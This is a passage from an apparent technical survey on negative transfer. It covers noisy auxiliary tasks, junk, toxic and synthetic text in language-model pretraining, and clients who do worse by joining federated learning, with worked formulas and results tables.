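This conflicts with the regression formula, where noise always makes a source worse. The regression uses the same coefficients for both tasks, so every error in the source labels affects the target's predictions. In the network, the tasks share only features, and a very noisy task gives the shared layer few consistent patterns to learn. A clean task can shape the shared layer strongly, which helps only if the main task needs the same features.

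More data from the second task made both effects larger. With 100 examples of the main task and up to 800 of the other, clean related data gave large gains and clean unrelated data did increasing damage. With only 100 examples of each task, the networks learned too little to benefit from the second task, and with very large datasets the main task had little left to gain. Deeper networks with nonlinear units showed the same trends but generally benefited less from joint training, so a task had to be more closely related to help.

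The theory doesn't fully explain the damage. Lee and Ndirango derive their predictions from a simplified student whose singular vectors match those of the noisy teachers from the start, so training changes only their strengths. For very clean tasks that are weakly related, the theory predicts a benefit of zero or below, though they leave the expansion as an exercise for the reader. They cite this prediction to explain the damage from unrelated tasks, but at exactly zero relatedness the theory predicts no effect.

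One possible explanation is that the main task's head can use every shared feature, including those that only the other task needs. Those features don't help predict the main task's true labels, so the head may use them to fit label noise. The model would learn these features early in training if the other task's labels were clean, but slowly or not at all if they were very noisy.

The noise in this design is also unusual. Lee and Ndirango add a random matrix to the teacher's weights and use the altered teacher to label every training example. The errors therefore follow a consistent rule, so the results may not carry over to independent mistakes, such as those of a careless annotator.

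### The weight on a related task

Lee and Ndirango gave both tasks equal weight throughout. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, vary the weight in a teacher-student model where the student sees a new example at every step. The shared layer learns, while the heads stay fixed at the teacher's values. For a linear network with equally noisy tasks and a small learning rate, the error relative to training on the main task alone is

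$$1 - \rho^2\,\frac{w(1-w)}{1+w}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the second task and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two heads. At zero correlation the second task has no effect, as in Lee and Ndirango's simplified theory. Otherwise, it helps at weights below 1, makes no difference at 1 and hurts above 1. The best weight is about 0.41 whatever the correlation, and it lowers the error by at most 17 per cent. With identical tasks and a weight of 2, the error is 67 per cent higher than without the second task.

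Even a perfectly relevant second task with labels as clean as the target's can do harm, because it makes each training step larger. With a constant learning rate, larger steps make the student fluctuate more widely around the right answer.

For identical tasks with unequal noise, the same reasoning implies that the source hurts when its weight exceeds $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_S^2$. At equal weights, any source noisier than the target therefore does harm, a much lower threshold than the factor of three in least squares. Halving the learning rate during joint training restores the factor of three. If an experiment uses the same learning rate with and without the source, some of the apparent damage from noisy labels may therefore come from the learning rate.

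### Finding shared features when noise levels differ

Inverse-variance weighting is simple for estimating a single number, but learning a shared representation means estimating directions. *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (Duchi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) shows how to weight the sources for this.

Suppose many phones each record $d$ quantities about their owner, and each owner's long-run averages depend on only $k$ underlying habits. All the owners' averages then lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace, which serves as the shared representation. Phone $i$ supplies $m_i$ observations, each equal to the owner's average $\mu_i$ plus random noise of typical size $\eta_i$. Both $m_i$ and $\eta_i$ can differ between phones.

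Principal component analysis, a standard method, multiplies each observation by its own transpose, adds up the results and takes the $k$ strongest directions. Each product includes the noise multiplied by itself, which never averages out. If the true value is 5 and the noise variance is 9, the squared observations average 34 instead of 25.

Duchi and colleagues instead multiply different observations from the same phone. The observations' errors are independent, so the products average 25, and for whole vectors they average exactly $\mu_i\mu_i^\top$. This works even if the noise is stronger in some directions than others, but it requires at least two observations per phone. The method then takes a weighted sum of these products over all phones and finds the sum's $k$ strongest directions.

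Averaging a phone's observations leaves a noise variance of about $\eta_i^2/m_i$. Let $r_i$ be this variance divided by $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the owners' averages. The weight on each phone is then proportional to

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{r_i\,(1 + r_i)}$$

This weighting is close to inverse-variance weighting when the noise is low or there are many observations. When a phone is very noisy, its weight falls faster, because each product contains noise multiplied by noise. With $\sigma = 1$ and ten observations per phone, $\gamma_i$ is about 9.1 for a noise variance of 1 and about 0.58 for a variance of 9. The noisier phone gets about a sixteenth of the other's weight, compared with a ninth in the parcel example.

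The one exception to the formula is that the $k$ most informative phones all get the weight of the $k$-th, because data from fewer than $k$ owners, however precise, cannot reveal all $k$ directions.

With these weights, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces has a sine of at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots}}$$

with the capped values in the sum. This holds with high probability when enough of the information comes from outside the top $k$ phones. Duchi and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, provided that $k$ is not too close to $d$. Adding a noisy phone increases the sum slightly, so the guarantee improves slightly. With equal weights, one extremely noisy phone can dominate their error bound. These are guarantees up to a constant, so they don't rule out a small loss from an added source,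 and the weights require knowing how noisy each phone is.

The method also works for regression if we multiply each input by its label and treat the product as the observation. With suitably standardised inputs, these products average to the source's coefficients. The method then recovers the subspace that contains the coefficients of all the sources.

### Noisy labels in larger models

Testing Lee and Ndirango's finding in larger models requires varying both noise and relatedness, but much of the evidence concerns noise alone. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) added two tasks with noisy labels to vision networks trained on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. Performance clearly dropped when all tasks had equal weight, while methods that adjust the weights to benefit the main tasks were robust to the noise. On PASCAL-Context, another image collection, several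 weighting methods lost less than 0.3 per cent and the paper's own method gained about 0.3 per cent. These results fit the parcel example, where the same noisy data hurt or helped depending on its weight.

Language models can be very sensitive to wrong answers. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data with different proportions of incorrect answers. With 10 per cent incorrect, the model already did much worse than it had before fine-tuning, when it was nearly perfect on the same tests, so the correct 90 per cent of the data did not make up for the rest. Incorrect answers may also share a pattern that the model learns, in which case more data would not average them out.

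Some studies had reported that language models trained with reinforcement learning learn almost as well from noisy or even random answers as from correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this result to correct answers left in datasets that were supposed to be entirely noisy. After re-checking the data, it found that noise severely reduced performance and that existing remedies, such as adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, did not compensate.

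Reweighting is harder in these cases than for the parcel. Each of the cheap scale's readings is labeled with the scale that produced it, so one weight can deal with them all. When a dataset mixes correct and incorrect answers, or a training corpus contains junk text, lowering the weight of the whole source also reduces the influence of its good examples. To reduce only the noise, the learner has to work out which examples are bad.

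## Low-quality text in language-model pretraining

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes encyclopaedia articles, spam and product listings. Developers usually filter it heavily. The DCLM-Baseline dataset, for example, keeps only about 1 per cent. The good and bad documents that remain train the same parameters, usually without labels identifying their sources.

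### Counting what a model has learned

With real documents, nobody knows how many facts a model could have learned, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people for *Physics of Language Models*. Each gives details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and the wording changes every time. The details are random, so a model can't guess them and has to store them.

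It takes $\log_2 S$ bits to record a choice among $S$ equally likely possibilities. For a model with $P$ parameters trained on $N$ people, Allen-Zhu and Li define the capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, as

$$R = \frac{N\log_2 (N_0/e^{a}) + N\log_2 (S_0/e^{b})}{P}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible sets of details. The model's average prediction losses on names and details are $a$ and $b$. A model that has learned no details spreads its predictions evenly over all $S_0$ possibilities, so $b = \ln S_0$ and the second term is zero. If the model predicts every detail with certainty, $b = 0$ and the second term is $\log_2 S_0$, or 47.6 bits, per person. With 100,000 people, each name adds about 11 bits, which brings the total to 5.8 million bits.

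Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

### Adding junk biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of junk for every useful token. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model saw each person about once at most, too rarely to learn anything about them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long. The comparison fits the definition of negative transfer because the useful data are the same with and without the junk.

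The table shows how much the model stored about the useful people, as a percentage of what it stored after 100 appearances without junk. In the last column, a special token marks the start of every useful biography.

| Appearances of each useful fact | Junk, no label | Junk, useful text labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | 100% |
| 600 | 67% | – |
| 1,000 | 77% | – |

The 77 per cent figure overstates the recovery. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times without junk stores about twice as much as the baseline, so adding junk still reduces capacity by more than half.

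The junk biographies are as accurate as the useful ones and are junk only because nobody will ask about the people in them. The problem in this experiment is therefore low relevance rather than errors. When the junk covered only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no damage, presumably because the model soon learned the facts about them and had nothing more to learn.

The label contains no information about anybody, and the model is given no indication that it marks useful text. Adding it still reduced a twentyfold loss to a twofold one, so most of the damage came from mixing the two kinds of text without marking them.

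### Labels on real web pages

A real document's web address can serve as its label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the address before each document for the first 90 per cent of training and leaves it out for the rest, so that the finished model works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of a model trained without them on 100 billion. Labels giving a quality score or a topic did not speed up training.

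This supports labelling sources, but it doesn't replicate the junk experiment, since it measures performance on general tasks rather than stored facts. Surprisingly, quality scores didn't help. Perhaps a model can already judge quality from the text, while the address adds information that the text lacks.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels helped when prompts were long and hurt when they were short. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the type of document from only a few words.

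### Facts that compete with good text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with educational web pages instead of junk. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25 per cent of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb once the biographies made up more than 30 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters had four times as many people to learn, and its accuracy rose from almost zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the text to 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent.

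More training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models recovered with far fewer repetitions, probably because a model can learn little from people who appear only once, whereas it can always learn more from ordinary web text.

Gu and colleagues explain the sudden jump by treating the model as having a fixed capacity that training spends where it reduces the loss most. In simplified form, if biographies make up a share $r$ of the text, the model learns them only when

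$$r\,g_{\text{bio}} > (1-r)\,g_{\text{web}}$$

where each $g$ is the reduction in loss on that kind of text from one more unit of capacity. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so $g_{\text{web}}$ is smaller and a lower share of biographies is enough.

The models learned about more people when some of the biographies were randomly removed than when they trained on the full set. If the biographies' total share of the training data stays the same, each remaining person appears more often, and so often enough to be learned.

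### Large models trained on everything

If the problem is limited capacity, low-quality text should not harm a large enough model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They applied five filters, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the sample, and trained models of different sizes on each version, with many passes over the data. They then measured the models' average loss on three cleaner collections of text.

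With 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to match one trained on four of the five filtered versions, but with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text gave better results than all five after enough training. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been too few for a fair test, but the unfiltered sample also gave better results than 100 million tokens of strictly filtered text.

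Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added worse text. Strings of random letters did little damage to large models. Real documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, since a shuffled document still shows which words tend to occur together. The exception was the largest amount, eight times the original sample, with which the model had not caught up when training stopped. The benefit also disappeared for the first word of a document, where the model cannot detect shuffling without a source label.

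Their explanation uses a linear model with $r$ shared directions and several tasks whose inputs lie at right angles to each other. The lowest possible excess error is

$$\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \dots$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the patterns the model has to learn, from strongest to weakest. With enough directions the sum is empty and the tasks stop interfering, much as in Wu and colleagues' result on the width of the shared layer. This calculation assumes unlimited data and inputs that show which task they belong to.

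Unfiltered text needs a great deal of computation to beat filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens to beat a standard filter, but about ten passes when there were 10 billion unfiltered tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would beat filtered text at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in data, so it is very uncertain. They still expect filtering to matter when computation is limited.

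### How strict a filter should be

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared the top 1 per cent of documents by quality with the next 9 per cent. The top 1 per cent gave better results early in training, but by 30 billion tokens the model trained on it had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the model trained on the larger set.

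The harm from repetition depends on the amount of repetition and the subject of the text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that a heavily filtered dataset can remain useful over several passes if developers adjust the training settings. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaced fresh text with repeats while keeping the number of tokens fixed. The loss on code, medical text and Wikipedia rose noticeably as the share of repeats grew.

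It is less clear how the best filter changes with the amount of computation. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work on models that learn from images and text, which concluded that filters should be looser when more computation is available. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by similarity to questions in standard tests and by default keeps the top 10 per cent. This filtering still helped across a thousandfold range of computation. According to scaling laws fitted to more than 500 models in that range, models trained on the selected text needed about a fifth of the computation to match the test scores of models trained on the lightly filtered source collection.

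*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied the share of documents that a quality classifier keeps, for several model sizes and lengths of training. It found no clear trend in the best share after allowing for random variation between results. The paper notes that this conflicts with *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, and attributes the difference to that study's reliance on extrapolation. The evidence therefore supports loosening a filter when good text runs out more strongly than it supports any particular formula for doing so.

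### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Some developers filter out abusive text so that models won't produce it, but this can also remove useful information. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing the most toxic 9 per cent of one large dataset reduced a model's tendency to produce toxic text by about 18 per cent, but made the model about 1 per cent worse at recognising such text.

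Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent. They then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores on Toxigen, a test with prompts about minority groups.

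| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |

Adding toxic text made the model worse before correction but improved every corrected version. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so correcting it disturbs the rest of the model less. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan. The benefit for steering began to shrink when more than 10 per cent of the training text was toxic.

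Strong steering raised the toxic-trained model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. The weakly steered model still did better on Toxigen than the strongly steered clean model, whose loss was 2.88, but it did worse on a second toxicity test. Whether the 4chan posts count as a harmful source therefore depends on whether one evaluates the model before or after steering.

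### Synthetic data and strong model collapse

Shuffled words and forum posts look different from ordinary text, so a large model can learn to treat them differently. Text written by another AI model, however, may look just like human text and still be wrong in places. Training on such synthetic data can make a model worse, an effect called model collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Strong Model Collapse* that in linear regression, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop the error from falling as the dataset grows.

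Real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but the coefficients that generate their labels differ. The excess risk on real data therefore follows Yang and colleagues' formula for pooling two regressions, with the synthetic data as the source. When the $n$ examples far outnumber the $d$ inputs, it is close to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the label noise, $p$ is the synthetic share of the data, and $c^2$ is the expected squared distance between the two sets of coefficients. Yang and colleagues kept the target data fixed and added source data, while Dohmatob and colleagues increased both. As both grow, the first term goes to zero, which leaves an error of $p^2c^2$ that more data cannot remove.

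With $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, the full formula gives these values.

| Examples per input | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.0100 |

At 10 per cent, the error stops falling at around 1,000 examples per input. At 1 per cent, the error's lower limit is 0.0001, which hardly matters until the dataset is very large.

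The result holds only if the synthetic share and the distance $c^2$ stay fixed as the data grow. If the model that generates the synthetic data also learns from more and more real examples, $c^2$ shrinks and so does the limit. The experiments on language models are less conclusive than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of simple stories and imitations written by a similar model. The imitations slowed the models' improvement, and the researchers expected it to stop eventually but didn't show that it did.

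The plateau also requires the learner to give synthetic examples a fixed weight. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that reweighting doesn't solve the problem, because any fixed positive weight leaves a permanent error and the best weight approaches zero as data accumulate. But a weight that shrinks in this way prevents the plateau. In the example with 10 per cent synthetic data and 1,000 examples per input, the best weight gives an error about 0.1 per cent lower than using the real examples alone, so the synthetic data add almost nothing but do no harm.

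They also tested repeated mixing, in which each new model generates the next round of synthetic data. When half of the data was real, five rounds made results improve with more data again, as they normally do, but the results were still worse than those from training on the real half alone. Both remedies require knowing which examples are synthetic, and so does accurately filtering those examples out, which would also work.

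Using a larger model does not reliably solve this problem. In the theory, poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, although this can reverse when a model has more parameters than training examples. Junk harmed Mohri and colleagues' larger models less, but that junk was recognisable. In the regression, by contrast, the same input has different answers in the real and synthetic data, and nothing in the input shows which applies.

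### Bad data or bad handling

False statements create the same difficulty. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital of France from enough sentences naming Copenhagen. They analyse a simple model that answers a question according to the share of similar training examples that give each answer. If a share $P$ of them is correct, filtering reduces the loss by

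$$-\ln\left(P + (1-P)\,\rho\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of wrong examples the filter keeps divided by the fraction of correct ones. A filter helps only if $\rho$ is below 1, which means it must remove wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Removing text that merely looks untidy may not do that.

Outright errors seem uncommon in Common Crawl, at least on academic subjects. Mohri and colleagues searched it for documents related to test questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. That makes $P$ about 0.94, so even a perfect filter would reduce the loss by only 0.07, compared with 0.69 if half the documents were wrong.

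A false sentence that looks like a true one is harmful in itself, because the model has no basis for discounting it. If the false sentences come mostly from certain websites, labeling text from those sites or giving it a lower weight could prevent much of the damage. The same applies to synthetic data from a known source. With the junk biographies, the label reduced a twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Only the twofold loss is evidence of harm from the junk itself, and three times as much training made up for it.

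Other results don't separate the two causes. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) further trained four language models on Twitter posts, and all four got worse as the proportion of junk rose. The junk had as varied a vocabulary as the other posts, so simple repetitiveness doesn't explain the decline. But a higher proportion of junk also means fewer ordinary posts, and comparing proportions can't show whether labelling the junk would have protected the models.

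## Clients who do worse by joining federated learning

In federated learning, every example comes from a known participant, or client, and the standard way to combine the clients' work is federated averaging. The server sends the current model to a group of clients, and each one trains it for several steps on its own data and sends back the changed model. The server then averages these models, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and starts the next round. The aim is to minimise

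$$\frac{n_1L_1(w) + n_2L_2(w) + \dots + n_ML_M(w)}{N}$$

where $L_i(w)$ is the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on the $n_i$ examples of client $i$. Pooling all the data would give the same loss, so federated averaging keeps the data private but has the same weakness as pooling. The average loss can be low even if the model suits a few clients badly.

Each client can also train a model alone, and this local training is the baseline for judging negative transfer.

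### Two hospitals and one average

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate exactly when clients gain or lose in simple estimation problems. Suppose two hospitals each want to know their own patients' average stay after an operation. Stays within a hospital have variance $\sigma^2 = 10$ around its true average, and the true averages have variance $\tau^2 = 1$ across hospitals. Each hospital has records of $n$ patients.

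A hospital that uses only its own records has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. If the two combine their estimates, both use the average of all $2n$ stays. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the true averages, the error for hospital 1 is

$$\frac{\theta_2-\theta_1}{2} + \bar\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average of $2n$ random deviations and has variance $\sigma^2/2n$. The difference between two independent true averages has variance $2\tau^2$, and halving the difference divides this by four. The expected squared error is therefore

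$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n} + \frac{\tau^2}{2}$$

When clients have 5 records each, combining lowers the error from 2.0 to 1.5, but when they have 20 each, it raises the error from 0.5 to 0.75. The break-even point is $n = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, which is 10 records per client here.

Bringing in more hospitals doesn't move this threshold. For $M$ hospitals of equal size, the error after combining minus the error alone is

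$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\left(\tau^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

Adding more hospitals makes the gain or loss larger but never turns one into the other. If a hundred hospitals with 20 records each joined, each would have an error of almost 1.0, twice what it would have alone.

When the hospitals differ in size, some can gain while others lose. The expected error for hospital $j$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \tau^2\,\frac{(N-n_j)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} n_i^2}{N^2}$$

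Suppose ten hospitals have 5 records each and one has 100. Combining lowers the small hospitals' error from 2.0 to 1.46 and raises the large hospital's from 0.10 to 0.19. The average over all eleven falls from 1.83 to 1.34, even though the large hospital's error nearly doubles.

Small clients can also do better without a large one. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, two clients have 5 samples each and a third has 25. The small clients each have an error of 1.50 as a pair and 1.55 when the large client joins, because it dominates the three-way average. The large client has an error of 0.41 in the group and 0.40 alone. The only stable arrangement is for the small clients to work together without the large one.

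### Mixing the shared model with a local one

Personalised federated learning gives each client its own version of the shared model. The simplest way is for the client to take a weighted average of the shared model and its local one. For two equal hospitals, the best weight on the other hospital's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2(\sigma^2+n\tau^2)}$$

This weight is a third when each hospital has 5 records and a sixth when each has 20, whereas plain averaging always uses a half. The table compares the expected errors. Its last two columns show how many pairs of hospitals have averages so far apart that combining makes both worse off, assuming that the hospitals' true averages follow a normal distribution.

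| Records each | Alone | Plain average | Best mixture | Pairs harmed by plain average | Pairs harmed by mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 16% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 32% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 48% | 11% |

When each client has 20 records, just over half of the pairs gain from plain averaging, but the expected effect is still a loss because the pairs that lose tend to lose more. The best mixture turns this expected loss into a gain but still harms about one pair in nine. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that clients don't know how unusual they are, so a client with an unusual average gives the others the same weight as any other client would.

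In expectation, some amount of mixing always beats working alone, just as a small enough weight on the source always helped in the regressions of Yang and colleagues. In *Optimal Model Averaging*, Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for estimating a single average, with very few assumptions about the data. Finding a good weight is harder because it depends on $\tau^2$, and two or three hospitals provide little evidence of how much hospitals differ in general.

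A client can do better still by weighting every other client separately. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with three clients that have 30 samples each and one that has 300. The small clients have an error of 0.333 alone and 0.278 as a group of three. Mixing their own models with a shared model that includes the large client gives them an error of 0.280, so they do better without it. With separate weights, their error falls to 0.269, and the large client's error also falls slightly, from 0.0333 to 0.0325. With the best separate weights, no client has a reason to prefer a smaller group, because it can always set an unhelpful client's weight to zero.

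### When one of the two extremes is good enough

More complicated models have no exact formula like the one for hospital stays. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, instead study how the worst-case error grows or shrinks with the amount of data. They measure the differences between clients by

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i\,\lVert w_i - \bar w\rVert^2$$

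where $w_i$ holds the best parameters for client $i$ and $\bar w$ is the weighted average of these over all clients. Leaving out constant factors, they prove the following guarantees on excess risk:

- Federated averaging achieves $1/N + R^2$.
- Local training achieves $M/N$, which is one over the number of samples per client.
- No method can guarantee better than $1/N$ plus the smaller of $R^2$ and $M/N$.

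Federated averaging achieves the minimax rate if $R^2$ is below about $M/N$, and local training achieves it if $R^2$ is above that. Like the threshold for hospitals, this one compares the variance between clients with the noise in one client's estimate. The proof requires a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum and clients with similar amounts of data.

A client can use this result without knowing $R^2$ by training both models, comparing them on held-out data and keeping the better one. Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure is as good as any personalised method in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

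The paper notes that the constant can matter in practice. With 10 records per hospital, both extremes give an error of 1.0 in the earlier example. The best mixture cuts this to 0.75 for two hospitals and about 0.5 for a hundred, without changing the rate. Personalisation can therefore still help, though the theorem limits how much.

Two popular methods fall between local training and federated averaging. FedProx trains a model for each client and penalises its distance from the shared model. With no penalty it reduces to local training, and with an unlimited penalty it reduces to federated averaging. Chen and colleagues suspect that FedProx achieves the minimax rate however much the clients differ, but they could not prove it. The other method, fine-tuning, runs federated averaging and then continues training on each client's own data. The journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized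 Federated Learning* (2023), proves that fine-tuning is also minimax optimal under some additional conditions.

### Sharing features instead of predictions

Clients whose correct answers differ may still need the same features, in which case they can train a shared representation while each keeps its own head. In *Learning with Shared Representations* (Niu, Su and colleagues, 2024), each client's regression has $d$ inputs, but the coefficients depend on only $k$ shared directions. Given these directions, a client needs to estimate only $k$ numbers from its own data instead of $d$.

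A new client with $m$ samples can learn all $d$ coefficients alone, with an error of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. If it uses features learned from $M$ existing clients with $N$ samples in total, its error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{Mdk^2}{N^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

The last term is the error in the client's head, which shrinks as the client gets more data. The rest is the error in the shared features, and the client's own data does nothing to reduce it. Niu and colleagues conclude that joining reduces the error rate only if

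$$m \ll \min\left\{\frac{N}{k},\ \frac{N^2}{Mk^2}\right\}$$

This assumes that the existing data represent all the shared directions about equally well.

With 100 inputs, 5 shared directions and 200 clients holding 50 samples each, $N$ is 10,000 and the two limits are 2,000 and 20,000, so the benefit disappears as the new client approaches 2,000 samples. The exact point depends on constants that the theory leaves out. The next table sets them all to one.

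| Samples held by the new client | Error alone | Error with shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 700 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

By these figures, joining neither helps nor hurts the client if it has about 700 samples. A typical existing client has 50, far below either estimate, so it benefits a lot from federated learning.

The clients as a whole still benefit. Learning the coefficients separately would take all 200 clients on the order of $Md = 20{,}000$ samples in total, while learning the shared features takes on the order of 700. Niu and colleagues therefore suggest contracts that reward clients with large datasets for taking part, since the other clients need that data more than the large clients need data from them.

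The client with 2,000 samples does worse by joining only if it must use the shared features unchanged. It could instead keep its local model, or start from the shared features and correct them using its own data. The calculation gives the error for only one way of joining, so it doesn't show that the other clients' data are useless to a large client.

### How many clients lose in practice

Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) reported in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* that many participants would have had a more accurate model if they had trained alone. This was partly because two protections that developers add to federated learning made the shared model less accurate. Differential privacy adds noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set, and robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual updates, which may come from an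 attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. Adapting the shared model to each participant's data, for example by fine-tuning, recovered enough accuracy to make joining worthwhile again.

Most later studies of personalised methods report only an average over clients. *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (Mueller and Street, 2026) also reports a negative transfer rate, which is the share of clients whose test score is more than 0.5 points lower than with local training. The margin is meant to allow for random variation between runs.

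They used six datasets:

- CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, which they divided among 20 clients in three ways, with different degrees of imbalance between the classes
- DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture, divided among 12 clients
- BraTS, brain scans from 8 institutions
- eICU, records of intensive-care patients from 50 hospitals
- single-cell data from 4 studies of the human pancreas
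- PaySim, simulated payments at 5 banks, some of them fraudulent

The strongest existing method overall was federated mutual learning (FML). Each client trains a private model and a common one, and each model learns partly from the other's predictions. The server averages only the common model. The table compares FML with local training and with Mueller and Street's method, FedDES.

| Data | Local score | FML score | Clients harmed by FML | FedDES score | Clients harmed by FedDES |
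|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most uneven | 87.3 | 88.3 | 15% | 89.6 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 72.8 | 75.3 | 8% | 77.7 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, least uneven | 68.5 | 71.1 | 12% | 74.1 | 0% |
| DomainNet | 46.2 | 50.2 | 19% | 57.3 | 0% |
| BraTS | 87.0 | 88.0 | 21% | 92.2 | 8% |
| eICU | 66.2 | 68.1 | 32% | 73.1 | 15% |
| Pancreas cells | 97.4 | 97.6 | 17% | 98.1 | 8% |
| PaySim | 23.7 | 22.4 | 60% | 25.1 | 13% |

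FML beat local training on average in every setting except PaySim, but in those seven settings 8 to 32 per cent of clients did worse with it. On eICU, the hospitals that did worse lost about 4 points on average, while the mean over all hospitals rose by about 2.

Some of these losses are probably due to chance. The smallest eICU hospital has about 300 patient stays, which leaves about 45 for testing, and at most about ten of those ended in death. The score gives deaths and survivals equal weight, so one more error on a death would lower it by about 5 points or more, ten times the margin. The pancreas data provide only 12 results, from four clients in three runs, so the 17 per cent for FML means two results.

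### Choosing among other clients' models

In FedDES, each client trains its own model and sends a copy to every other client, without averaging the models into one. Each client then trains a small network, called a router, to select the models that are likely to be right about a given input, based on how each model did on similar examples from the client's own training data. The final prediction is a weighted average of the selected models' predictions. A hospital can thus rely on its own model for its usual patients and on another hospital's model for a group it rarely treats.

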